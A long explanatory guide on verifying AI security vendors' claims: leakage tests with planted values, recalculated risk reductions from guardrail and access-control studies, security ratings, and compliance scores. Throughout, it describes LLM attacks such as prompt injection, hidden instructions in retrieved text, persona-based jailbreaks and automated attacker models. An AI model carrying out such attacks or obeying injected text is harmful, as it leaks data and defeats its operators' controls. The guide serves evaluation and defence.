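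Permissions are even harder to imitate. *Securing the Agent* uses three invented tenants with 100 documents each, whereas a real company has shared folders, forgotten groups and employees who recently changed departments. Some tests skip permissions altogether. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) reports no leaks of personal data with access control, but it simulated access control by making the data unreachable. A buyer can make the test more realistic by planting canaries in a copy of its own document store, with the existing permissions intact.

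### Verifying a claim of zero leakage

To trace leaks to their source, the tester first plants a different value in each place that could leak: restricted documents, another user's session and the system prompt. Some values should be random codes and others realistic names, addresses or false facts, because a filter may catch only one kind. Memorised training data needs a separate test, in which the vendor plants values before training or the tester compares outputs with known training text. The tester should also confirm that an authorised user can obtain each document containing a planted value through the assistant. Otherwise, zero leaks may only mean that retrieval never found the documents.

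Next, people with different permissions ask the same questions. They should include someone with access, someone who never had it and someone who has just lost it. Shared conversations need their own test, because an assistant that checks only the permissions of the person asking could reveal a document to everyone else in the conversation. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that an assistant should use a document only if everyone in the conversation may see it.

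The tester keeps the unfiltered outputs, the retrieved passages and any visible reasoning. In Ahrend and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average leakage rate from 52.3% to 86.3%, so a search of ordinary short answers could miss many leaks. System logs also matter. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) found no leaks between tenants, but it tested only what attackers could obtain through prompts, not leaks through shared logs or database credentials.

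Finally, the tester states what the search covered, including the prompts and how the system ran. One of Feng and Stiller's codes shows why. None of the 4,096 prompts extracted it when the researchers ran them one at a time, but one did when they ran the same prompts in batches of eight, and a separate automated search with other prompts extracted it too. Zero leaks in a test are not proof of a true rate of zero, but a vendor could defend a statement like this one:

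> Users without access sent these 2,000 prompts to this version of the assistant, with these settings. None of the 60 planted values appeared in the raw answers or visible reasoning, in full or in base64. Two people read every conversation and found no paraphrases, translations or partial disclosures of the values, and no answers from which they could deduce one. The test did not cover system logs or memorised training data.

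## Recomputing a percentage reduction in risk

A vendor that has measured a failure rate with and without its product can advertise the difference as a reduction in risk. The arithmetic is quick to check, but it is much harder to establish whether the difference is real and whether a lower failure rate means lower risk.

### Rates and risk

A vendor can report a fall in the failure rate from p₀ to p₁ as an absolute reduction, in percentage points, or as a relative reduction, which is the fall divided by p₀. The relative figure doesn't show the starting rate. A guardrail that cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 40% and one that cuts it from 0.2% to 0.1% both achieve a 50% reduction, but the first prevents 400 successes per 1,000 attacks and the second prevents one. The relative figure also depends on which outcome the vendor counts. If failures fall from 10% to 5%, that is a 50% reduction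 in failures but a 5.6% increase in safe answers, from 90% to 95%.

Neither figure is a reduction in risk, because risk also depends on how often attacks come and what they cost:

residual risk = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × average loss per success

A company that faces several kinds of attack calculates the annual loss from each kind and adds the results. Suppose it faces 2,000 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1,000, so it loses $100,000 a year. A guardrail that lowers the success rate to 3% cuts the loss to $60,000. The risk falls by 40%, the same as the success rate, but only because the number of attacks and the cost of each success stay the same. If attackers retry after being blocked and send 3,300 attacks instead of 2,000, the loss rises to $99,000. If there are still 2,000 attacks but the guardrail stops mainly crude ones, and those that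 still succeed cost $1,700 on average, the loss is $102,000.

Vendors' reductions often cover only the middle term. The 27% reduction for the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 was a fall in the success rate and nothing else. Calling a figure "residual risk" does not guarantee that it includes the other two terms either. Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, uses this formula:

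residual risk = inherent risk × (success rate with the mitigation / success rate without it)

Inherent risk, as Aydin calculates it, is little more than the attack success rate on a new scale. The calculation also includes the impact of an attack and a modifier for differences between models, but Aydin sets the impact to 1 for all seven kinds of vulnerability, and the modifiers all lie between 1.00 and 1.13. It does not include attack frequency.

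The scale is also a problem, because Aydin stretches it so that the lowest of the seven scores becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. Identity confusion, in which an attacker talks a model into a persona with different rules, gets an inherent risk of 0 despite a median success rate of 21.7%. Source interference, in which an attacker plants false claims for the model to rely on, gets 5.21 with a success rate of 55.9%. If Aydin had left identity confusion off the list, source interference would have had the lowest score, and its inherent risk would have dropped to 0. Its residual risk would then have fallen from 6.87 to 0, and it would no longer have called for extra monitoring under Aydin's illustrative thresholds.

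Aydin's experiments are more useful than the scale. Over 12,180 trials on seven kinds of model, the effect of the same defences ranged from a 96% reduction in successful attacks to a 135% increase. A percentage reduction measured on one model is therefore weak evidence of how well the defences will work on another.

### A reduction of 36.8%, or 2.64 points

*Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* (Mohan, Nambiar and Janardhan, 2026) reports a 36.8% relative risk reduction when an operator adds 150 written rules to a model's system prompt. Mohan founded Yonih Ventures, and the rules are named after Mohan ("Madan DBC"), so the figure comes from someone with an interest in the product.

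To write the test prompts, the researchers had Claude 3 Haiku play the attacker in five-turn conversations with a target model. They planned one conversation for each combination of 30 risk domains and five strategies, such as role play or posing as an authority. At the end of each one, the attacker wrote up the best attack it had found as a single prompt. The finished set has 260 prompts. (One for each combination would make 150, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

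Models from three families then answered the prompts under three main conditions: with no system prompt, with a generic instruction to be safe, factual and polite, and with the 150 rules. A majority vote of three model judges decided whether each answer counted as a failure.

| Arm | Failure rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7.19% | – | – |
| Generic instruction | 7.15% | 0.04 points | 0.6% |
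| 150 rules | 4.55% | 2.64 points | 36.8% |

Including the generic instruction is good design because it tests whether any safety prompt would have done as well. Recomputing the reduction from the printed rates gives 36.7%, which differs from the headline figure only because of rounding. In absolute terms, the rules prevented one failure for every 38 attack prompts.

The rates are harder to reconcile with the number of prompts. No whole number of failures out of 260 produces 7.19%, 7.15% or 4.55%, and neither does any whole number out of 780, the total if one model from each family answered every prompt. The rates may be averages of the 30 domain rates, or some answers may be missing. A buyer would need the failure counts, which the paper doesn't give, to find out.

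The results table also has no confidence intervals, although the methods section promises them. For two independent groups of n answers, the 95% margin of error on the absolute reduction is

1.96 × √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n ]

With 260 answers in each arm, the margin is about ±4.0 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 6.7-point reduction to a 1.4-point increase. With 780 independent answers, the margin is ±2.3 points, which would make the reduction distinguishable from zero, but the relative reduction could still be anywhere from about 5% to 58%. Three models' answers to the same prompt are not fully independent, so the appropriate margin probably lies between the two.

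These margins are calculated as if the arms were separate groups, but each prompt went to every arm. A paired analysis compares only the prompts whose outcomes differed. The whole-number counts closest to the reported rates are 19 failures in 260 prompts without the rules and 12 with them. If the same 12 prompts failed in both arms, the rules fixed seven answers and spoiled none, and chance would produce a result that one-sided 1.6% of the time. If no prompt failed in both arms, the rules fixed 19 answers and spoiled 12, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time, even though the failure rates are the same as in the first case. Mohan and colleagues describe the right paired test, McNemar's, but do not report its result beside the headline figure. Readers could run the test themselves if they had the numbers of answers fixed and spoiled.

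The evidence for single domains is much weaker. With 260 prompts across 30 domains, each domain has about nine prompts, or 26 answers from three models. To allow for 60 comparisons, the paper sets its significance threshold at 0.00083. For one domain to pass, the rules would have to fix at least 12 answers and spoil none, but at the average failure rate a domain has only about two failures to fix.

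If the domain results are right, they still matter to security buyers, because the 36.8% mostly does not measure how often attackers get past a model's defences. The rules beat the generic instruction most clearly on overconfidence, invented citations and logical inconsistency. The two performed about equally on jailbreaking and social engineering, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to the models' own safety training. The failure rate rose in several domains, including one that tests how models handle typing errors.

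A buyer should also ask which arm the attacks were developed against. The attacker refined its prompts on "the target model", and the paper does not specify whether that model had the rules. If it did not, the attacker tailored its prompts to the unprotected system, and part of the reduction may only show that those prompts work less well on a different system. Mohan and colleagues also tried inserting an instruction to override the rules, and the failure rate rose only from 4.55% to 4.83%, but they tested just one fixed instruction. A fairer test would give the attacker the same number of conversations with each arm and compare the best attacks it found against each.

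Judge error could also produce the whole effect if the judges' false-positive rate were about 2.7 percentage points lower on answers given under the rules. The paper acknowledges that the judges may favour text written in the style of the rules, and nobody has yet compared their verdicts with human labels.

Even a real reduction of 36.8% would shrink against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once 97.6% of the time without the rules and 90.3% of the time with them, a relative reduction of about 8%.

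### Putting a price on attacks

Unlike most, Moulton and colleagues at Dakota State University include losses. They built a retrieval system from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers, and attacked it with the open-source scanner Garak. They repeated the attacks with each of three controls: access control, redaction of personal data from retrieved text, and NeMo Guardrails, an output filter from Nvidia.

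The table shows how many attempts succeeded. "Divergence" means getting the model to repeat the attacker's text, and "attack generation" means using a separate model to write prompts that provoke failures.

| Attack | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | Average assumed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | $185,000 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | $73,667 |
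| Direct prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | $53,667 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | $3,700 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | $35,167 |

The researchers estimated the chance of an attack succeeding with Laplace's rule, (s + 1) / (n + 2) for s successes in n attempts, which never gives exactly 0 or 1. They assumed a minimum, most likely and maximum loss for each attack. For example, they assumed that a successful theft of personal data costs between $5,000 and $500,000, most likely $50,000. They ran 10,000 simulations for each case and found that access control cut the total expected loss from $313,712 to $18,966, or 94%.

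A reader can check this without a simulation. The average of the assumed loss distribution is the sum of its three values divided by 3, so

expected loss = (s + 1) / (n + 2) × (minimum + most likely + maximum) / 3

For personal data with no control, this gives 51/52 × $185,000 = $181,442, compared with $181,223 in the simulation. Over all five attacks, the totals are about $313,600 without controls and $19,200 with access control, so the 94% reduction is correct under the study's assumptions.

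The same check changes the result for NeMo Guardrails. The study reports that the filter reduced the expected loss by $1,456, a return of five cents per dollar spent. But the only success count that changed was for divergence, and it rose slightly. The exact formula shows that the expected loss increased by about $100, so the reported saving is random variation in the simulation.

The 94% reflects the simulation's assumptions as much as access control itself. Because the simulated control put the personal data out of reach, zero leaks were guaranteed. It is less clear why this also stopped all 500 direct prompt injections. The results section describes access control as denying or rewriting requests that fail its checks, but according to the methods section, the simulated version only blocked retrieval. If access control had stopped only the personal data leaks, its reduction would have been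 57%, the same as redaction's.

Redaction's 57% reduction depends just as heavily on one row, personal data. Without that row, redaction lowers the expected loss from $132,489 to $130,740, or about 1%. Most of the remaining reduction comes from attack generation, where successes fell from one in 25 attempts to none.

Attack frequency is missing altogether. Adding up the five expected losses amounts to assuming that each kind of attack happens exactly once. Changing how often attackers go after personal data, compared with each of the other four attacks, gives very different results for redaction:

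| Attempts on personal data for each attempt of every other kind | Reduction from redaction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 1 (the study's implicit assumption) | 57% |
| 10 | 91% |

The losses are uncertain too. Moulton and colleagues took their ranges from IBM's 2024 breach report, but other published averages are far above their $500,000 maximum. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach in 2025 at $4.4 million worldwide and more than $10.2 million in the US. If the average loss for personal data were $4.4 million and the other losses stayed the same, redaction would reduce risk by about 95%. Those averages are for whole breaches, though, and one leak from a chatbot may cost much less. Real losses also have no fixed maximum. According to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' body, the median annual loss from a breach is nearly $3 million, while the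 largest tenth of losses in 2024 averaged more than $28 million.

The researchers assigned every control the same cost, $30,000, to isolate differences in effectiveness. They disclose this assumption, and it is reasonable for their purpose, but the resulting "return on control" figures, 9.83 for access control and 5.97 for redaction, don't reflect what either control actually costs. Using the study's loss figures, redaction would have the better return if it cost less than about 61% as much as access control.

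### What zero failures can show

Redaction stopped all 50 attempts to extract personal data, but that does not mean it would stop the next 50. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 attempts with no successes, the upper bound on the chance of success is 5.8%. A control that lets through one attack in 20 would still block all 50 about 8% of the time. Laplace's rule gives a lower figure, 1.9%, because it averages over the plausible values instead of setting a limit. Using the upper bound, the expected loss from personal data is about $10,800 per attempt, three times the figure from Laplace's rule.

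Turning the formula around gives the number of attempts a vendor needs to support a claim at 95% confidence.

| Claimed attack success rate | Attempts needed with no successes | Attempts needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 0.01% | about 29,960 | about 47,400 |

A vendor should fix the number of attempts in advance, because stopping at a convenient moment can undermine these numbers. The attempts also need to be independent and typical of the attacks the claim covers. A buyer may learn little more from fifty rewordings of one request than from a single attempt.

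Showing that a rate has fallen usually takes more data than showing that it is low. A tester needs about 1,240 independent answers in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7.19% to 4.55% in an unpaired comparison. Pairing can reduce that number considerably if most prompts fail in both arms or neither.

### From test results to real incidents

Running more test prompts cannot show how often real attackers will attack or what those attacks will cost. Measuring that requires comparing the number of incidents or insurance claims at organisations that use a control with the number at similar organisations that do not.

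Conventional cybersecurity has a longer record of such comparisons, and the reductions reported for the same control can differ widely. Woods and Seymour (2024), who both have posts at the cyber insurer Coalition, reviewed 18 of these comparisons in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. A Microsoft study found that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, cut the risk of an account being compromised by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared organisations on 11 controls, multi-factor authentication had the weakest link to fewer claims. Organisations without it were 1.44 times as likely to make a claim, a relative reduction of about 31% for those that had it. For "hardening", which includes steps such as closing unneeded network ports, the ratio was 5.58, a reduction of about 82%.

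Several things could explain the gap between 99% and 31%. Organisations may forget to protect some accounts, and Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers than the average Microsoft account. The 31% is also only a correlation, and organisations that adopt one control tend to be better run in other ways. In one study in the review, companies with multi-factor authentication were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% against 81%), although a login check does nothing to restore encrypted files. A correlation can also understate a control's effect. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks because they are attractive targets.

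None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and 11 came from industry. Woods and Seymour point out that a vendor is unlikely to publish a study showing that its product does not work. They are somewhat reassured that the evidence favours routine maintenance, such as installing patches promptly, over anything a vendor could sell.

Researchers checked a British set of basic security controls against a random sample of known software vulnerabilities, in a study that resembles many AI security tests. Of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected their invented companies, the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5%. But real attackers do not choose at random, and only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited. The 98.5% is therefore weak evidence of the share of real attacks that the controls would stop.

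### Do security ratings predict breaches?

Commercial security ratings are the closest parallel to a security score for an AI product. Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan an organisation's internet-facing systems for signs like outdated software and open ports, and turn the results into a score. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) quotes the vendors' claims. Bitsight says that companies rated 400 or below, on a scale from 250 to 900, are five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above. SecurityScorecard says that companies graded F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those graded A.

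Marsh McLennan tested Bitsight's ratings against insurance data in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, published in 2022. Bitsight supplied ratings for 365,000 organisations, and Marsh McLennan matched about 12,000 of them to its own insurance clients. It compared each rating at the start of a year with the incidents that followed, so an incident could not have lowered the rating meant to predict it. Companies rated below 500 were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or more. Bitsight had no access to the claims, which is a real safeguard, but the study lists no funder, and the two companies were already business partners. InsuranceNewsNet published their announcement of a collaboration that included joint research, *BitSight and Marsh McLennan Collaborate to Bolster Organizations Cybersecurity Performance*.

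Even with a ratio of 4.8, most low-rated companies have no incident in a given year. The overall incident rate was 2.35% a year. If the rate among the best-rated companies were 1.5%, for example, it would be 7.2% among the worst-rated, so about 93% of the worst-rated would have no incident. The overall rating was also a weaker predictor than four of its own components, including how quickly a company installs security updates. Bitsight planned to use the results to revise its formula, which is sensible, but the revised rating then needs testing on new incidents.

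The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found a similar pattern in a larger sample, which Carrier Management (2024) puts at more than 62,000 companies and over a thousand material claims. The worst fifth of companies were almost seven times as likely to make a claim as the best fifth, according to Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights*. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) describes the analysis as independent, though Bitsight provided the data and hosts the report.

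Differences in company size can distort such ratios. In its slides, Gallagher (2022) named revenue as the best predictor of claims. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, a 2023 study with Marsh McLennan, reports an incident rate of 1.6% for companies with revenue under $100 million and 9.9% for those above $1 billion. Even if ratings predicted nothing beyond company size, low-rated companies would have about 2.5 times the incident rate of high-rated ones if 80% of them were in the largest group and 20% in the smallest, with the shares reversed for high-rated companies.

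Size cannot explain everything, because SecurityScorecard found factors that predicted incidents within three of its four revenue groups. (The study has a puzzle of its own. Its incident rates for the four groups average 3.9% when weighted by the number of companies, but it gives the overall rate as 3.1%.)

*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) dealt with size more directly. The study matched 257 US hospitals that had a breach with 331 similar ones that had not, then used a model that controls for every fixed characteristic of a hospital. Each extra rating point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, and 100 points with about 45% lower odds. This is better evidence than a comparison of different companies, though another change at the same time, such as new technology, could still explain the result.

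The hospital study's probabilities warrant more caution than its odds. At a rating of 300, the estimated chance of a breach in a year was 49.4%, with a 95% interval from 21.5% to 77.2%. At ratings of 450 and above, the interval included zero. For low-rated hospitals, the abstract gives a range of 14% to 33%, but the discussion gives 38.3% to 49.4%. Because the researchers deliberately built a sample in which 44% of the hospitals had been breached, these probabilities don't apply to hospitals in general. Bitsight supplied the ratings but no funding, though Johnson was an early adviser to the company and holds options in it.

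Other studies show how much results depend on the outcome measured and the companies covered. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) used Bitsight data on nearly 37,000 organisations to link risky network services to botnet infections, which a security team may clear up before anyone loses money. Jacobs worked at Bitsight. In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) point out that internet scans often miss small and medium-sized companies, so they predicted breaches from the technology on companies' websites instead. They found that ransomware victims differ from the victims of other incidents. Karir works at SignetRisk, a risk analytics company.

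Together, these studies make it likely that security ratings help predict which companies will have incidents. They do not show that a company can cut its risk to a fifth by moving from the lowest rating band to the highest, because companies in those bands differ in many other ways.

A vendor of AI guardrails would need similar data to validate a claim about risk, and ordinary insurance statistics may not separate out the relevant incidents. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* sorts 10,402 claims by causes such as ransomware, phishing and staff mistakes, but has no category for AI systems. The vendor would also need a large sample. At Marsh McLennan's incident rate of 2.35% a year, a study would have to follow about 3,900 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 36.8% reduction. If only a tenth of those incidents involved AI, and the guardrail affected no others,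 the study would need about 40,000 companies in each group to detect the same percentage reduction in AI incidents.

A vendor with many customers could get better evidence from fewer of them by counting smaller events, such as confirmed leaks or unauthorised actions by an AI agent, because these happen more often than insurance claims. It could also turn on a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its customers a few months before the rest. Random selection would make the customers in the two groups similar in size, industry and general competence, which no study of security ratings has been able to do.

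## Checking a compliance-alignment score

A buyer can check how the vendor got from the text of a law to a compliance-alignment score. Insurers can compare a security rating with later breaches, but a compliance-alignment score can be checked against an outcome only if a regulator or court rules on the product, and most products never get a ruling.

### From a legal duty to a number

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act sets no numeric level for "appropriate", so anyone who builds a score has to choose one.

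The score's builder also chooses which provisions to include and turns each into controls, meaning specific things to check. For example, a cybersecurity provision could become a check for resistance to prompt injection, restricted access to the model's weights, or both. The builder then picks the evidence for each control, which could be a benchmark, a report from professional testers or a written policy. Finally, the builder sets the grades and weights used to calculate the score.

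Suppose a vendor weights ten provisions equally, scores 90 out of 100 on each of nine, and measures a prompt injection success rate of 4% for the tenth. The total depends on how the vendor converts that 4% into a grade. If the grade is the percentage of attacks that failed, it is 96 and the total is 90.6. If the vendor passes any rate below 5%, the grade is 100 and the total is 91. If it passes only rates below 1%, the grade is 0 and the total is 81.

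Averaging also models the law poorly, because a company that meets nine duties and breaks the tenth has still broken the law.

### Grading a model's answers

When Mohan and colleagues tested their 150 rules, they also had their three model judges rate the answers from 1 to 10 for compliance with four frameworks: the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, SOC 2 (criteria for auditing a service company's controls) and ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for how an organisation manages AI).

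| Condition | EU AI Act | NIST | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7.82 | 7.65 | 7.58 | 7.71 |
| Generic instruction | 7.89 | 7.71 | 7.64 | 7.76 |
| 150 rules | 8.50 | 7.90 | 8.02 | 8.11 |

The bare model's score of 7.71, in the top row, is more revealing than the highlighted 8.50. It is above the paper's 7.0 threshold for an acceptable score. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, not a model on its own, so the judges cannot have been rating compliance with it.

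The same problem affects much of the AI Act. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires a risk management system, Article 11 requires technical documentation and Article 14 requires human oversight. A chatbot could fluently describe oversight procedures that do not exist. A judge reading its answer cannot see whether the provider keeps a risk register or whether any employee has the authority to switch the system off.

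The mapping from risks to articles is also loose. In its sample of 15 entries, the paper maps jailbreaking to Article 5, which bans practices such as social scoring and manipulative techniques. A model's resistance to jailbreaks is not evidence that the company using it avoids social scoring. Two entries in the AI Act column cite the GDPR, a different law.

The improvement is also hard to explain, because adding the 150 rules barely changed how well the answers followed them. The judges rated adherence at 8.60 without the rules and 8.70 with them, a difference within the margins of error if the two groups of answers were independent. Yet the AI Act score rose by 0.68, nearly seven times as much. The judges may have rewarded answers that sounded more like compliance documents, since Mohan and colleagues observe that the rules add warnings and explanations.

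### Mapping benchmarks to the law

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) took six ethical principles from the preamble of the Act and used the Act's articles to derive technical requirements under each. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, the company LatticeFlow AI and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, then matched published benchmarks to these requirements. For resistance to cyberattacks, they used two collections of tests in which manually written prompts are designed to hijack a model's task, extract its hidden instructions or make it break a rule.

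They scored 12 models from 0 to 1 on each benchmark and took simple averages at every level, reasoning that the Act does not rank its requirements. Readers can trace each score back to an article and a benchmark, a clear advantage over asking a judge for a mark out of ten.

Readers can also see which duties the tests could not measure. Human oversight had no test, because it concerns how people deploy a system. Explainability had no adequate benchmark. All 12 models scored 1 for protecting personal data, but only because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them. All 12 scored 0 for traceability, because none had a built-in watermark to identify its text as machine-generated.

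GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84. Its transparency score of 0.71 would have been about 0.95 without the zero for traceability, so one missing feature accounts for most of the shortfall. Mistral 7B was the weakest model against attacks, at 0.27, but it averaged 0.68 across all the requirements. A perfect score against attacks would have raised that average only to about 0.75. The total is therefore a poor guide for a buyer concerned with security, who needs the score for attacks instead.

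Which model ranks higher can also depend on how the scores are averaged. Yi-34B leads Mixtral 8x7B 0.75 to 0.74 when the five principles with tests count equally, but trails it 0.68 to 0.69 when the individual requirements count equally.

Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that COMPL-AI is not an official audit tool and that it tests the model without the rest of the system. They say they cannot translate its scores into verdicts on compliance until concrete standards exist. They also concluded that none of the 12 models they tested fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training, so they considered even the model with the best score, 0.84, non-compliant. All 12 models are now long out of date.

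### Scoring an organisation's documents

Company records are better evidence for duties such as risk management. Bhaladhare (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, describes a tool that asks an organisation for evidence on 30 controls, drawn from NIST's framework and two ISO standards. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the evidence and scores each control from 0 to 5. A spoken or written assurance with no document behind it gets 1, a formal policy that the organisation applies consistently gets 3, and an automated control with a record of continuous improvement gets 5. The final percentage is

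compliance score = sum of the control scores / (5 × number of applicable controls)

Bhaladhare chose 30 controls partly so that an assessment would fit into two or three hours, and put five in each of six areas so that no area would dominate. Declaring a control inapplicable changes the percentage, which rises if the removed control had scored zero.

Bhaladhare tested the tool on three invented organisations, writing their documents to represent low, moderate and high maturity. A company with an HR chatbot scored 23%, one with an internal helpdesk assistant 33%, and a bank with a financial advice tool 71%.

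The thesis's other figures do not all agree with these percentages. The average scores per control were 0.80, 2.20 and 4.03, which divided by 5 give 16%, 44% and 81%. A separate table of scores by area does match the 23% and 71%, and the bank's control-by-control log gives 72%, but the helpdesk's area scores also give 44%, not 33%. The organisations rank in the same order in every version, so the tool can probably tell careful organisations from careless ones, at least when someone has written the documents to show the difference. But a buyer who required a score of at least 40% could not tell whether the helpdesk had passed.

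The score also depends on what the tool receives. Early on, the tool could not read Word files properly, so the model gave controls with evidence in those files 2 at most. One of the documents scored 4 once the tool could read it. Seven controls scored too low because the person running the session did not upload the right evidence. A real company might deliberately withhold evidence, such as a damaging report from its own testers. Bhaladhare also warns that a company with extensive but empty policies can score higher than its practices deserve.

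Two people scored all 90 controls (30 for each organisation) without seeing the tool's scores. They gave the same score on 65 controls (72.2%). The tool agreed with their consensus on 81.1%, but under an easier rule that counted any score within half a point of their average as agreement. If one person gave 2 and the other 3, that counted as a disagreement between them, but the tool was counted as agreeing with the consensus whether it gave 2 or 3.

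Both people knew Bhaladhare and could see the score range Bhaladhare expected for each control. An appendix lists the file containing those ranges among the evidence for every control, so the model may have seen them too.

The two people sometimes agreed on a score that did not follow the scale. For example, the HR chatbot's company only gave its assurance that it tested the system against attacks. The model gave this control a 1, as the scale requires, but both people gave it a 3.

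### Agreement beyond chance

Chance alone would produce some of the agreement between the two people. For the bank, one gave six 3s, twenty-two 4s and two 5s, and the other gave eight 3s, sixteen 4s and six 5s. If they had assigned those scores to controls at random, they would have agreed 46% of the time. Bhaladhare does not report a chance-corrected figure (Cohen's kappa) or the full table of paired scores needed to calculate one.

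*Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, applies the same correction to an earlier step, mapping controls from one framework to another. Companies now use language models for this because the frameworks are so large. The Alliance's own AI Controls Matrix, for example, has 243 control objectives. Voicu warns that when most controls belong to one category, a mapping can have an accuracy of 85% but a kappa of only 0.4.

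In an invented example, an expert and a model each classify 100 controls as either policy or technical protection.

| | Model: policy | Model: technical |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: policy | 78 | 8 |
| Expert: technical | 7 | 7 |

They agree on 85 controls. The expert labels 86% as policy and the model 85%, so the agreement expected by chance is

0.86 × 0.85 + 0.14 × 0.15 ≈ 0.752

kappa = (0.85 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) ≈ 0.40

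A kappa of 0.4 is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so Voicu is a little harsh in calling it barely better than a weighted coin flip. But a model that labeled everything "policy" would have been right 86 times, and this one recognised only 7 of the 14 technical controls, the kind a security buyer cares about most.

On a scale from 0 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 the same as one between 0 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, so it suits maturity scores better.

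Voicu also shows why agreement is not enough. In a demonstration, a language model sorted 20 of the Alliance's controls by their role in managing risk. Kappa between the model and a human expert was high, at 0.847. The article also reports 0.924 for four raters, but three of them were runs of the same model, so half of the comparisons were between the model and itself. The model never invented a category. However, it matched a separate mapping derived from published sources on only 7 of 11 controls, and rewording a control without changing its meaning changed the label about a fifth of the time.

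The model did worst on pairs of controls with similar wording but different roles, where one control assesses a threat and the other resists it. It told them apart in only three of eight pairs. The sample is small, but the mistake is serious for a compliance score because a company could get credit for blocking attacks when it only monitors them.

### Does compliance track security?

Firewalls are a rare case in which compliance scores can be compared with measured protection. SecureIQLab (2026) tested 12 cloud firewalls, which filter network traffic and are not AI guardrails, with more than 4,500 attacks between July and October 2025. They averaged 94.3% for compliance, 66.7% for security, and 48.7% against advanced evasion, which includes attacks hidden in encrypted traffic. SecureIQLab says it funded the test itself and that no vendor influenced it, although it sells vendors reprints and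 the right to display its badge.

The averages show that products can meet compliance benchmarks and still miss about half of the harder attacks. Because the announcement does not give scores by product, readers cannot tell whether the firewalls with the best compliance scores were also the most secure. Security scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%, so a buyer who saw only the 94.3% average would not have known how much security varied between products.

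One reason for such gaps is that many controls require a company to have a process without measuring how well it works. On Bhaladhare's scale, a company can score 4 for adversarial testing if it has a formal programme, tracks the success rate of prompt injections over time, reviews the results on schedule and links them to fixes. Two companies that do all this could both score 4 even if 30% of attacks succeed against one and 0.3% against the other.

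Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, distinguish governance activity, such as policies and dashboards, from governance that helps people notice and correct problems, and distinguish both from lower risk. They had GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lender that applies NIST's framework, and a language model scored the 120 responses. The simulated staff readily turned the framework into activity, but plausible reductions in risk were harder to achieve. A simulation is weak evidence about real lenders, but the distinction is useful when checking a vendor's score.

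Software that automates compliance checks has a similar limit. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) argues that established products such as Vanta and Drata compare settings from cloud accounts with a list of controls, while an AI system's risk also depends on behaviour that only active testing can reveal. Some of the researchers work in industry, and the paper proposes a competing design. That design also relies on settings and activity records, so a buyer would still need someone to test the system by attacking it.

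### What an outsider can confirm and who decides the rest

Outsiders with the vendor's working papers can check much of a compliance-alignment score. A lawyer can check whether each control follows from the provision it cites and whether the list leaves out any duties. An auditor can check that the documents exist, that they apply to the product on sale and that employees follow them. Two graders can score the same evidence independently and publish a table of their scores. If these checks succeed, the vendor can say that its product met a stated share of a published list of controls, but it cannot present that share as the degree to which the product complies with the law.

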